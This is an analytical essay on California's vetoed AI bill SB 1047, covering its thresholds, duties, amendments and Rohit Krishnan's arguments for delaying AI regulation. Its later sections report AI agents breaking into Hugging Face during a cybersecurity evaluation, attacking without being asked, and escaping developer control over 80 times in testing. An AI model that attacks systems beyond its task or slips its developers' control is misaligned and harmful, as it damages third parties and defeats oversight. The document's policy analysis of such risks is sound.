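# Rohit Krishnan's case against California's SB 1047 and similar AI safety laws

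## What SB 1047 would have required, and who argued over it

Rohit Krishnan is an engineer and economist who writes Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter about technology, economics and business. Krishnan has run a hedge fund, worked as a venture capitalist and built startups, and now builds AI platforms. In 2024 Krishnan opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have put safety duties on companies training the largest AI models.

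Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Before it passed, Wiener and the committees published ten amended versions. Some of the changes were large, so an objection to the May text may not apply to the August text. The provisions below are from the August text unless another date is given.

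### Which models the bill covered

Wiener aimed the bill at frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the drafters used a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They set it at 10^26 operations, the figure President Biden's executive order on AI already used.

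The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and used computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost. The bill also regulated computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26 threshold. In June 2024 legislative staff described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

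From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operations figure every year. The agency could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature passed another law. The dollar figure was likely to become the real limit anyway, because as computing gets cheaper, a developer can go further past 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented older chips.

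Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which adjusts its parameters. Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the developer's duties for it. Many summaries mention only the $10 million, but at Clark's prices 3×10^25 operations would have cost $21 million to $33 million, so the operations threshold was harder to meet.

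Below that line, the result was a derivative model, and the original developer could keep some responsibility for it. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives. This mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because their developers cannot know who will change them or how.

Read literally, the definition counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars fits neither category. The drafters probably did not intend this gap. The bill still required the developer to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, which included fine-tuning no matter how little it cost.

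### What a developer had to do

All the main duties concerned "critical harm", and the bar for that was high. The term covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
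- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Under SB 1047, a developer would not have been responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, or for harm done by other software to which its model had not materially contributed.

Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the precautions, the testing procedure, the conditions for shutting the model down and how the protocol itself could be changed, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company also had to make a senior employee responsible for compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, give the attorney general the full copy on request, and review the protocol every year.

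The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy and derivative under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, already included an assurance to open-source users that their downloads would not contain a kill switch.

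Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for those other purposes.

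"Reasonable care" is a term from negligence law for the precautions a sensible person would take in the circumstances. Californians already owe one another a similar duty. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's hearing on 2 April, lists the existing rule that people are liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Under SB 1047, a court judging a developer's care would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer that fully followed its own protocol could still have lost if the protocol was poor.

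From 1 January 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, to the attorney general.

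The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest. A developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a breach or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish them for doing so. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers working on such risks, and it covered warnings about models below the threshold and about conduct that broke no law. Separately, operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut down what those customers were running.

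### Enforcement and the new board

The bill would have let the attorney general sue for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for violations after the first. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

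The state could have acted before a disaster. An imminent threat would have been enough for the penalty, and the attorney general could have sought an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without showing harm. Smaller fines for cluster operators and auditors, starting at up to $50,000, would not have depended on harm either.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations and guidance that a state agency issued under the law. Two worries about such arrangements recur in the dispute. The first is regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator is steered toward the interests of the firms it is meant to restrain. One board seat was reserved for the AI industry, though no member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The second is regulatory drift, in which later use and litigation make a law broader or more obstructive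 than its drafters intended. The bill left some room for drift through a catch-all category for harms of "comparable severity", annual guidance that could make the duties more specific, and a clause requiring courts to construe the act liberally. The fixed $100 million floor worked against drift.

### How the text changed

The bill was quite different when Wiener introduced it. The first column below describes the February text of the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The second describes the text of 16 May, which the Senate passed, and is based mostly on the June version that the California Legislature published with the replaced wording still in it. The May penalties are taken from the committee analyses of April and June, which describe the same scheme.

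| | February 2024 | May 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance or general capability; no cost floor | Over 10^26 operations, or enough computing to expect the performance that 10^26 bought in 2024; no cost floor | Over 10^26 operations *and* over $100 million; some large fine-tunes |
| Derivative models | Any copy, however heavily modified; only independently trained models fall outside | Same | A fine-tune becomes a new model at 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |
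| Perjury | Developer certifies under penalty of perjury that a model qualifies as safe | Same, for a renamed exemption | No perjury clause; a senior officer signs a compliance statement |
| Frontier Model Division | New office in the Department of Technology | Same | Gone; an existing agency issues rules, which the new board approves |
| Penalties before harm | Civil penalties possible without harm; injunctions need harm or imminent risk | Same | Main penalties need harm or imminent risk; injunctions do not |

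The rules in the last row changed over the summer. In the early versions, the attorney general could seek a fine without harm but needed harm or an imminent threat to get an injunction. By August, the attorney general needed harm or an imminent threat to seek a fine but not to get an injunction.

The bill's coverage changed most on 5 June, between the second and third columns of the table, when Wiener added the $100 million floor and removed the clause on similar performance. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained that week that critics had feared the clause would catch smaller developers as the technology improved. The June text also set the first threshold for separating a derivative from a new model, at 25 percent of the computing used for the original. Later amendments replaced the percentage with the fixed figures in the table.

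The standard of proof also changed. In February a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Wiener's drafters later renamed this the limited duty exemption, and in June they changed the test to "reasonable assurance", adding that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. The Assembly committee removed the exemption that month. The August amendments that dropped the perjury provisions and the Frontier Model Division also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

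### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Business groups objected early, and the California Chamber of Commerce was reporting its opposition by 5 April, the week the bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee (CalChamber 2024). Opposition grew quickly in late April, much of it online, and spread well beyond the trade associations. Krishnan posted briefly about the bill on X on about 30 April. The bill then had no cost floor, set no limit on how far a derivative model could stray from its original, and still contained a perjury provision. Krishnan's other known remark on the bill came in August, two months after the cost floor was added.

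None of this slowed the bill much in the Senate, which passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Wiener announced the last major amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, credited them to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments did not win over the business coalition, and CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) still urged a no vote. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August. The Senate had to vote again on the amended text and approved it 30–9 the next day.

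The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill. Its supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the editorial board of the *Los Angeles Times*. Its opponents included OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce, the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, also opposed it.

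On 29 September, Newsom (2024) rejected the bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, mainly because of how it determined which models to regulate. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. The bill's text supports his criticism, because apart from the whistleblower rules, it did not cover a model that cost $50 million to train, however dangerous, and the state agency had no power to extend coverage to it.

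Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether people deployed a model in high-risk settings, let it make critical decisions or gave it sensitive data. He wrote that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was right that developers had the same duties however a model was used, but his criticism is less fair about the purpose of those duties, because developers had to guard only against critical harm.

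In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He added that a California-only law might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on empirical evidence. The legislature did not override the veto, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year, which Newsom signed.

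## Krishnan's argument that broad AI rules came too early

Krishnan's fullest statement on SB 1047 is a newsletter post from 29 September 2024, the day of the veto. In it he mentions having argued about the bill before, but he mostly discusses what California should do next. His two remarks while the bill was pending, in April and August, are very short. The reasoning behind them is clearer in two longer essays on AI risk, though neither mentions the bill.

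In the April post on X, Krishnan grouped SB 1047 with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and two environmental review laws, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). He argued that all of these began with good intentions and went wrong.

The post gives only the comparison, but the argument behind it is a familiar one about regulatory drift. Legislators worry about a real danger and write a broad duty because they cannot list every case in advance. Years later, people with other aims use the broad wording for their own purposes. Builders then give up on projects that legislators never meant to stop, and nobody counts the loss because the projects never existed. In the post on the veto, Krishnan warned that cutting off innovation would "fill up the invisible graveyard", meaning the people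 whom a delayed technology would have saved.

### The comparison with environmental and nuclear law

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) is a good example of a law whose scope grew after it passed. It requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. When the legislature passed it in 1970, many people took it to cover public works such as roads and dams. Two years later the California Supreme Court held, in *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors*, that it also covered private building that needed a permit, which extended it to ordinary housing.

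Almost anyone can sue over an inadequate study. A neighborhood group in Berkeley sued over the University of California's growing student numbers, and a judge froze enrollment. In early 2022 the university expected to enroll about 3,000 fewer students than planned, until the legislature changed the law that March. Senator Wiener, the author of SB 1047, agreed with Krishnan at least about CEQA. His office said the threat of a lawsuit alone is enough to stop or shrink many projects, especially in low-margin industries like housing and childcare.

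SB 1047 would have been harder to use this way because only the attorney general could have enforced its safety duties. A rival company or an angry neighbor could not have sued under them to delay a model. Officials could still have gradually changed how the law was applied, for instance through the annual guidance, and the April text that Krishnan was reacting to was broader than the final one.

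The nuclear comparison has a different weakness. The NRC has to approve a reactor before anyone can build it, whereas SB 1047 let developers assess their own models and exposed them to a lawsuit if they did it badly. California's own nuclear law may be a better example for Krishnan. As Sierra Daily News reported in *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, the state has for 50 years prohibited new reactors until the federal government develops a viable way to dispose of high-level waste. The government still has not, so no builder can meet the condition, however safe its reactor is. (High construction costs and slowing demand for electricity also discouraged new reactors from the 1970s on, so the law cannot take all the blame.)

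Governments eventually loosened these rules, but it took about half a century, and they may have gone too far. Davis Vanguard (2026) reported that new federal orders had made "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, that a representative of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had told the agency to "rubber stamp" new reactors, and that hundreds of staff had left. In California, a 2025 law exempted nearly all manufacturing plants from CEQA. The following year, Senator Blakespear's office announced a bill to restore some of the protections (*Sen. Blakespear Introduces Legislation to Balance CEQA Reforms*).

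Krishnan's later example, a US limit on encryption exports, went wrong because its drafters misjudged how companies would respond, not because anyone stretched its wording. In his 2025 essay *Governing AGI*, he recalled that in the 1990s the US capped the encryption keys in exported software at 40 bits, to keep strong cryptography out of foreign hands. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a machine testing a billion a second would get through in 18 minutes. Software companies did not want to maintain separate American and foreign versions, so the weak one became the global default and made Americans less secure too.

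All these examples are failures, but a defender of SB 1047 could pick successes. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in the same year that California passed CEQA, and the act had broad aims and allowed private lawsuits. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the act's 1990 amendments would produce about $2 trillion of benefits in 2020, at a cost of about $65 billion. The agency was assessing its own program, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 30 for the costs to exceed the benefits. Good intentions and broad wording are therefore poor predictors of failure, and Krishnan would need another reason to think SB 1047 would end up like CEQA.

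But the Clean Air Act does fit his argument about timing. By 1970 people could see the smog, doctors had linked it to deaths, and regulators could measure the pollutants. Krishnan thought nobody had comparable evidence or measurements for AI.

### What evidence would have been enough

In August 2024, two former OpenAI employees criticized the company for opposing SB 1047 after calling for regulation. Krishnan replied that any given regulation can be bad. Mowshowitz agreed, but pointed out that OpenAI had made only one specific criticism in its letter, that the federal government should handle the matter, and had not promised support if that objection were resolved. Krishnan's point applies to every law, so although it can answer the charge of hypocrisy, it does not show that SB 1047 was a bad bill.

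The post on the veto is more specific. Krishnan listed three dangers that the bill's supporters had in mind at one time or another:

- a model improves itself into a superintelligence and kills everyone;
- an AI agent causes large-scale devastation, for example through an autonomous cyberattack;
- a person uses a model to do something terrible, such as attacking the power grid or developing a bioweapon.

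Krishnan thought the bill had started at the top of this list and moved down as people asked questions, mainly because there was "no evidence for the top two examples at all". But he acknowledged "some small indications" that could go either way. He also doubted that models would stay harmless, since one that can rewrite 240,000 lines of C++ in Python must also be able to do a lot of damage.

Krishnan argued that people would have to believe two things to regulate AI pre-emptively. The first is that they know roughly what will happen as models get bigger, with something like the rigor of climate research. The second is that AI companies are hiding capabilities or flaws that could do enormous damage, as tobacco and oil companies are said to have done. Without both, he wanted the law to deal with misuse and high-risk applications, for instance by requiring anyone who uses AI to develop a nuclear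 reactor to show that the output is safe. He thought the 17 AI bills Newsom had signed in the previous month, on topics such as deepfakes and watermarking, were at least sufficient for now.

He also rejected the argument that California might as well pass such a light bill and build on it later. He thought a rule's light burden was no reason to adopt it if legislators were unclear about what it would achieve.

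I think the condition about hidden flaws is the weakest part of this.

When a company hides a flaw, outsiders usually learn of it from whistleblowers, audits or lawsuits. SB 1047's audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections would have produced some of that evidence. Krishnan wanted the government to study AI much more closely, and suggested an equivalent of the Congressional Budget Office to work out AI's benefits and harms. But he warned against adding overseers and agencies before anyone knew what to do with them. An office with no access to the companies' own test results would have had trouble finding anything they wanted to hide.

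Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a broader version of this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argued that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed that governments begin with rules that help people find and study the risks.

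Krishnan also shared some ground with SB 1047, since much of the bill's definition of critical harm concerned weapons and cyberattacks, the sort of misuse he thought regulators should target. The disagreement was over who should carry the duty. Making a bioweapon is already a serious crime, and another law about how to use a chatbot is unlikely to deter someone prepared to commit mass murder. A duty on the developer might stop some of these people, but it would burden a company that has done nothing wrong.

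### The Strange equation

Krishnan's doubts about AI catastrophe are older than the bill. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Krishnan, in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, proposed what he called the Strange equation. He modeled it on the Drake equation, with which the astronomer Frank Drake estimated the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying together the things that have to go right for one to appear. Krishnan multiplied the things that would have to go wrong:

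Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

Each term is the probability of one condition.

| Term | Condition | Krishnan's comment |
|---|---|---|
| I | The AI has real intelligence | Computers may be near the brain's raw capacity, but evolution also gave people long-distilled knowledge |
| A1 | It has its own goals and acts on them | ChatGPT only reacts |
| A2 | It can act successfully in the world | Models still get physics, history and causality wrong |
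| U1 | Nobody can control it | People already struggle to explain what complex software does |
| U2 | It has no rivals of its own kind | Competing agents have historically kept one another in check |
| A3 | Its morality is alien | Humans train it, so it may well learn to care about them |
| S | It can improve itself | Human villains run into diminishing returns; an AI might not |
| D | It deceives people | Otherwise they would see the danger and switch it off |
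| F | It develops fast | Otherwise they would have time to test and correct it |

Krishnan's own estimate was much lower than most others, including forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus and the estimate in a well-known report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Because the equation multiplies nine probabilities, someone who thinks each condition is more likely than not can still end up with a tiny risk. If every condition has a 50 percent chance, the product is 0.5^9, or about 0.2 percent. At 80 percent each it is 13 percent, and at 90 percent it is 39 percent.

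Multiplying the nine probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. Krishnan assumed that they were, on the grounds that an AI could be deceptive without being uncontrollable, or self-improving without being fast. But this shows only that one condition can hold without another, which doesn't make them independent. Many people smoke without getting lung cancer, even though smoking makes lung cancer much more likely.

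Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes extremely capable, and that each of the nine conditions is 90 percent likely if it does and 10 percent likely if it does not. Each condition still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all nine is about 19 percent, roughly a hundred times the earlier figure. This example assumes too strong a link, since capability may have little to do with whether an AI has rivals or an alien morality. If those two conditions are independent at 50 percent each, the chance of all nine is about 6 percent, still 30 times the earlier figure.

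Krishnan partly answered this. He wrote that people would adjust each factor with the others in mind, for instance by asking how likely an AI is to be uncontrollable *given* that it is as intelligent as a human. This method is correct and doesn't assume independence, but it requires the later factors to be a good deal higher than they would be on their own. He also accepted that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", and set aside the case of an AI vastly more intelligent than humans, which is close to the case that worries many of the people he was arguing with.

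The other problem is that a catastrophe may not require all nine conditions, and dropping one with a 50 percent probability doubles the result. A commenter on Manifold Markets' *Which "Scary AI Equation" will become the most well-known equivalent*, a betting market on whether the equation would catch on, objected that a catastrophe clearly does not require all nine and that Krishnan had set the individual probabilities too low. Krishnan himself mentioned the argument that several AIs might coordinate, in which case rivals would not keep each other in check.

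Even a correct Strange equation would have been of very little use in judging the risk of the weapons and cyberattacks that SB 1047 covered, because a person can use a model to make a weapon without the model having its own goals, deceiving anyone or improving itself.

Writing the equation left Krishnan "vastly more sympathetic" to people with AI safety concerns, which had seemed silly to him when he started. He still saw almost no chance of solving the problem without "direct iterative messing about with the tools as they're built".

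### Whether the evidence would come in time

Krishnan applied the same idea to policy, including on a podcast in August 2023. In *4 dangers of artificial intelligence*, his example was the stock market's 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers and improved market transparency. "Once we knew the boundaries of how things failed," he wrote, people found ways to work around them.

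This worked partly because the damage was reversible. Prices recovered most of their losses the same day, and the exchanges canceled many of the worst trades. Regulators could not undo an epidemic in the same way. Krishnan wrote that if AI began to seem deceptive or malicious, "we already have a plan, and plenty of nukes at the ready". He may have been joking, but the essay offers no other plan.

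The policy analyst Dean Ball made a fuller case for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*. Ball thought SB 1047 was premature. He said he would not necessarily be shocked if clear evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon, but legislators could then write a bill based on that evidence and aimed at the most likely dangers, instead of "stabbing in the dark". His argument is easier to defend than the Strange equation because it does not require the risk to be small. An article in The Dispatch made a similar argument using real options, an idea from finance about the value of being able to decide later. Regulators who wait to see where problems arise avoid committing to the wrong rules.

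Waiting preserves the option to regulate later only if the evidence arrives before the damage and leaves enough time to act. SB 1047 gives some idea of how long acting takes. Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and if Newsom had signed it, its audits would have begun in January 2026, almost 23 months later. In *Governing AGI*, Krishnan wrote that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in 23 months, so a law written for one year's models would take effect on very different ones. That is a reason to act early, but also to expect early rules to fit badly. Krishnan did not settle when to regulate in that essay, and his closing questions included "When's even the right time to get involved?"

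A commenter on Krishnan's post about the veto warned of another risk in waiting, that if something goes wrong first, the response will be lawsuits and "panic legislation". Someone worried about regulatory drift has particular reason to fear laws written in a panic.

Some writers take positions in between. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argued that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts now to keep their options open. Ball later moved in a similar direction. According to Wiblin's summary of a September 2025 interview, Ball favored "robust" measures that people are unlikely to regret, because many precautions against catastrophe also make ordinary products safer and more reliable.

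### The evidence since the veto

The best evidence for Krishnan's side comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists or models released since mid-2025.

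The evidence on hacking supports Krishnan's argument less well. In *4 dangers of artificial intelligence*, he had predicted that defenders would be the first to use AI that was good at finding security flaws. This more or less happened in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. However, defenders went first because Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and another developer might have released it.

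The federal government responded roughly as Ball had hoped. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* described an order, signed in June 2026, under which companies share new frontier models with the government for cybersecurity testing. If a model passes a classified threshold, the government gets exclusive access for up to 30 days. The order deals with one demonstrated danger and came within months of the evidence, but it is voluntary, so companies can decline the tests.

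Then in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This was nowhere near the devastation on Krishnan's list, but there is now at least some evidence of AI agents carrying out serious attacks that nobody asked for.

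## Whom the bill would have burdened: thresholds, liability, open models and startups

In his remarks on SB 1047, Krishnan mostly discussed whether to regulate AI models yet and said little about particular clauses. Other opponents raised the detailed objections, and several of them were criticizing versions of the bill that Wiener later changed.

### Thresholds that go out of date

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and would soon cover startups. The computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and some startups had already raised more than $100 million to train theirs. The firm compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which would apply to today's smartphones.

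That comparison works for a law with only an operations threshold, because each year more companies can afford 10^26 operations. But the August text also required the computing to cost more than $100 million, so falling prices would have moved models outside the bill. If a developer could carry out 2×10^26 operations for $40 million, the run would exceed the operations threshold, but the model would fall outside the bill because it cost too little. At Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of $70 million per 10^26 operations, the same run would have cost $140 million, and the bill would have applied.

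The bill's original February wording had the opposite effect. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match the benchmark performance of one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of its own training cost. If better methods let a small company reach that performance with 3×10^25 operations, it would pay only $6 million at the lower prices in the example, and the bill would still apply. More small companies would reach the 2024 level every year. Andreessen Horowitz's objection to the February bill was therefore a good one, but the cost floor had mostly resolved it by August.

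The firm was right that the version of the bill it read set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Wiener added the $10 million minimum later that month. The firm also argued that the fine-tuning threshold would quickly cover more models, because at least three existing models had exceeded 3×10^25 operations, when none had 16 months earlier. But those models had been trained from scratch, and the clause applied only to people fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

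The amount a startup has raised is also a poor guide to whether the bill would have covered it. A company with $150 million would have been well below the floor if it spent a third of that money on computing for one model, but above the floor if it spent nearly all of it on one training run. In the second case, the model would be no less dangerous because the company was new.

The cost floor protected small companies, but it made the law worse at tracking dangerous models. If the cost of training a model to a given capability fell tenfold a year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in a year and $1 million in two. Even if the cost fell only threefold a year, the model would cost about $11 million in two years.

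A model dangerous enough to justify the bill's duties in 2024 could therefore have fallen outside them a few years later. This supports Newsom's complaint about smaller models more than Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about startups. A capability test would keep up better, but developers need to know whether the law applies before training, when they can only guess how capable the model will be.

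### Who is responsible for misuse

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compared an AI model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. The maker of a general tool cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. Howard argued that if the law makes developers liable anyway, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to build such tools. He wanted the state to regulate risky uses instead, in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Krishnan similarly prefers rules on misuse and high-risk applications.

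Ng (2024), in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, worried that developers could be judged in hindsight. Safeguards might seem sensible when a model is released, but a few years later, when people think differently about AI, a prosecutor might persuade a jury that they were unreasonable. Even leading researchers disagreed about which protections were appropriate, so Ng did not see how an ordinary team could know.

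Howard's comparison shows that perfect prevention is impossible. His objection was stronger against the April text, which he was writing about and which set a stricter standard. The August text required only reasonable care and excluded harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere, an exclusion that covers most of what a web browser contributes to a crime.

Some opponents described the standard as much stricter than it was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that critics said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" safety, when the bill then required reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean certainty. The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. But perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake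 would not have been enough. Ng's worry about juries doesn't depend on misreading the bill, because nobody can be sure what a jury will find reasonable when the industry has few settled practices.

According to Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener replied that AI developers were already liable under existing law. Brookings agreed, and thought the bill largely clarified what reasonable care meant for the biggest models. Andreessen Horowitz answered that most software comes with a contract between developer and user, which in practice blocks many negligence claims for purely financial losses. But the worst harms the bill dealt with were deaths and physical damage, and many of the victims would have had no contract with the developer.

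The firm was still right that the bill added something. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the act to its customers. It would also have required courts to look past company structures that developers set up to unreasonably avoid liability. The audits and the duties before training were new as well. Supporters could not consistently argue that the bill would burden developers little because it only restated existing law, and also that it would do much for public safety.

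California has since tested how far existing law goes by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

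*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, which roughly means endangering the community. Bonta did not sue for negligence, a claim usually brought by whoever was hurt, which here would be Hugging Face. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

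The suit supports the opponents in one way, since the state could sue without SB 1047. But no judge has ruled on it yet, and California Attorney General Bonta had trouble finding out what happened. He says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and that it answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

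SB 1047 would have given Bonta the full safety protocol and audit report on request. OpenAI would also have had to report some incidents within 72 hours, including cases of a model acting on its own, but only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It could have argued that most of the 80 did not increase that risk.

The suit doesn't settle Howard's objection, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no customer had misused a general tool. But it does suggest that developers still face vague legal standards despite the veto, since "public nuisance" is at least as hard to define as "reasonable care".

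### Open-weight models

Howard also argued that openness makes AI safer because it lets more experts examine a model and makes society less dependent on a few companies. Opponents thought the bill threatened open-weight models by making developers responsible for other people's modifications and by imposing the shutdown requirement.

The early rule on modifications was badly drafted. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 10^26 operations, and a stranger then uses another 10^26 to train it further on virology papers. Under the May text, the result was still a derivative, so the original company could have been held responsible for it even though someone else had done half the training. Brookings counted this among the bill's real problems. Under the August text, the stranger would have become the developer of a new covered model if the extra training cost more than $10 million.

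The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li claimed the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers do not control a model once people have downloaded it. In an 11 August 2024 letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Senator Wiener said the bill was clear that this duty ended when a model left the developer's possession.

The text at the time was not that clear, because it limited the shutdown requirement to *derivatives* that the developer controlled but did not put the same limit on the covered model itself. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed this out to Wiener nine days earlier. The August amendments added that limit. Brookings was unsure whether to call Li's claim a misrepresentation.

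After these changes, the main deterrent to releasing an open-weight model was the duty of reasonable care. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with copies other people have downloaded. According to Brookings, a committed person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model could substantially help someone build a weapon, a jury might well find that publishing it was unreasonable.

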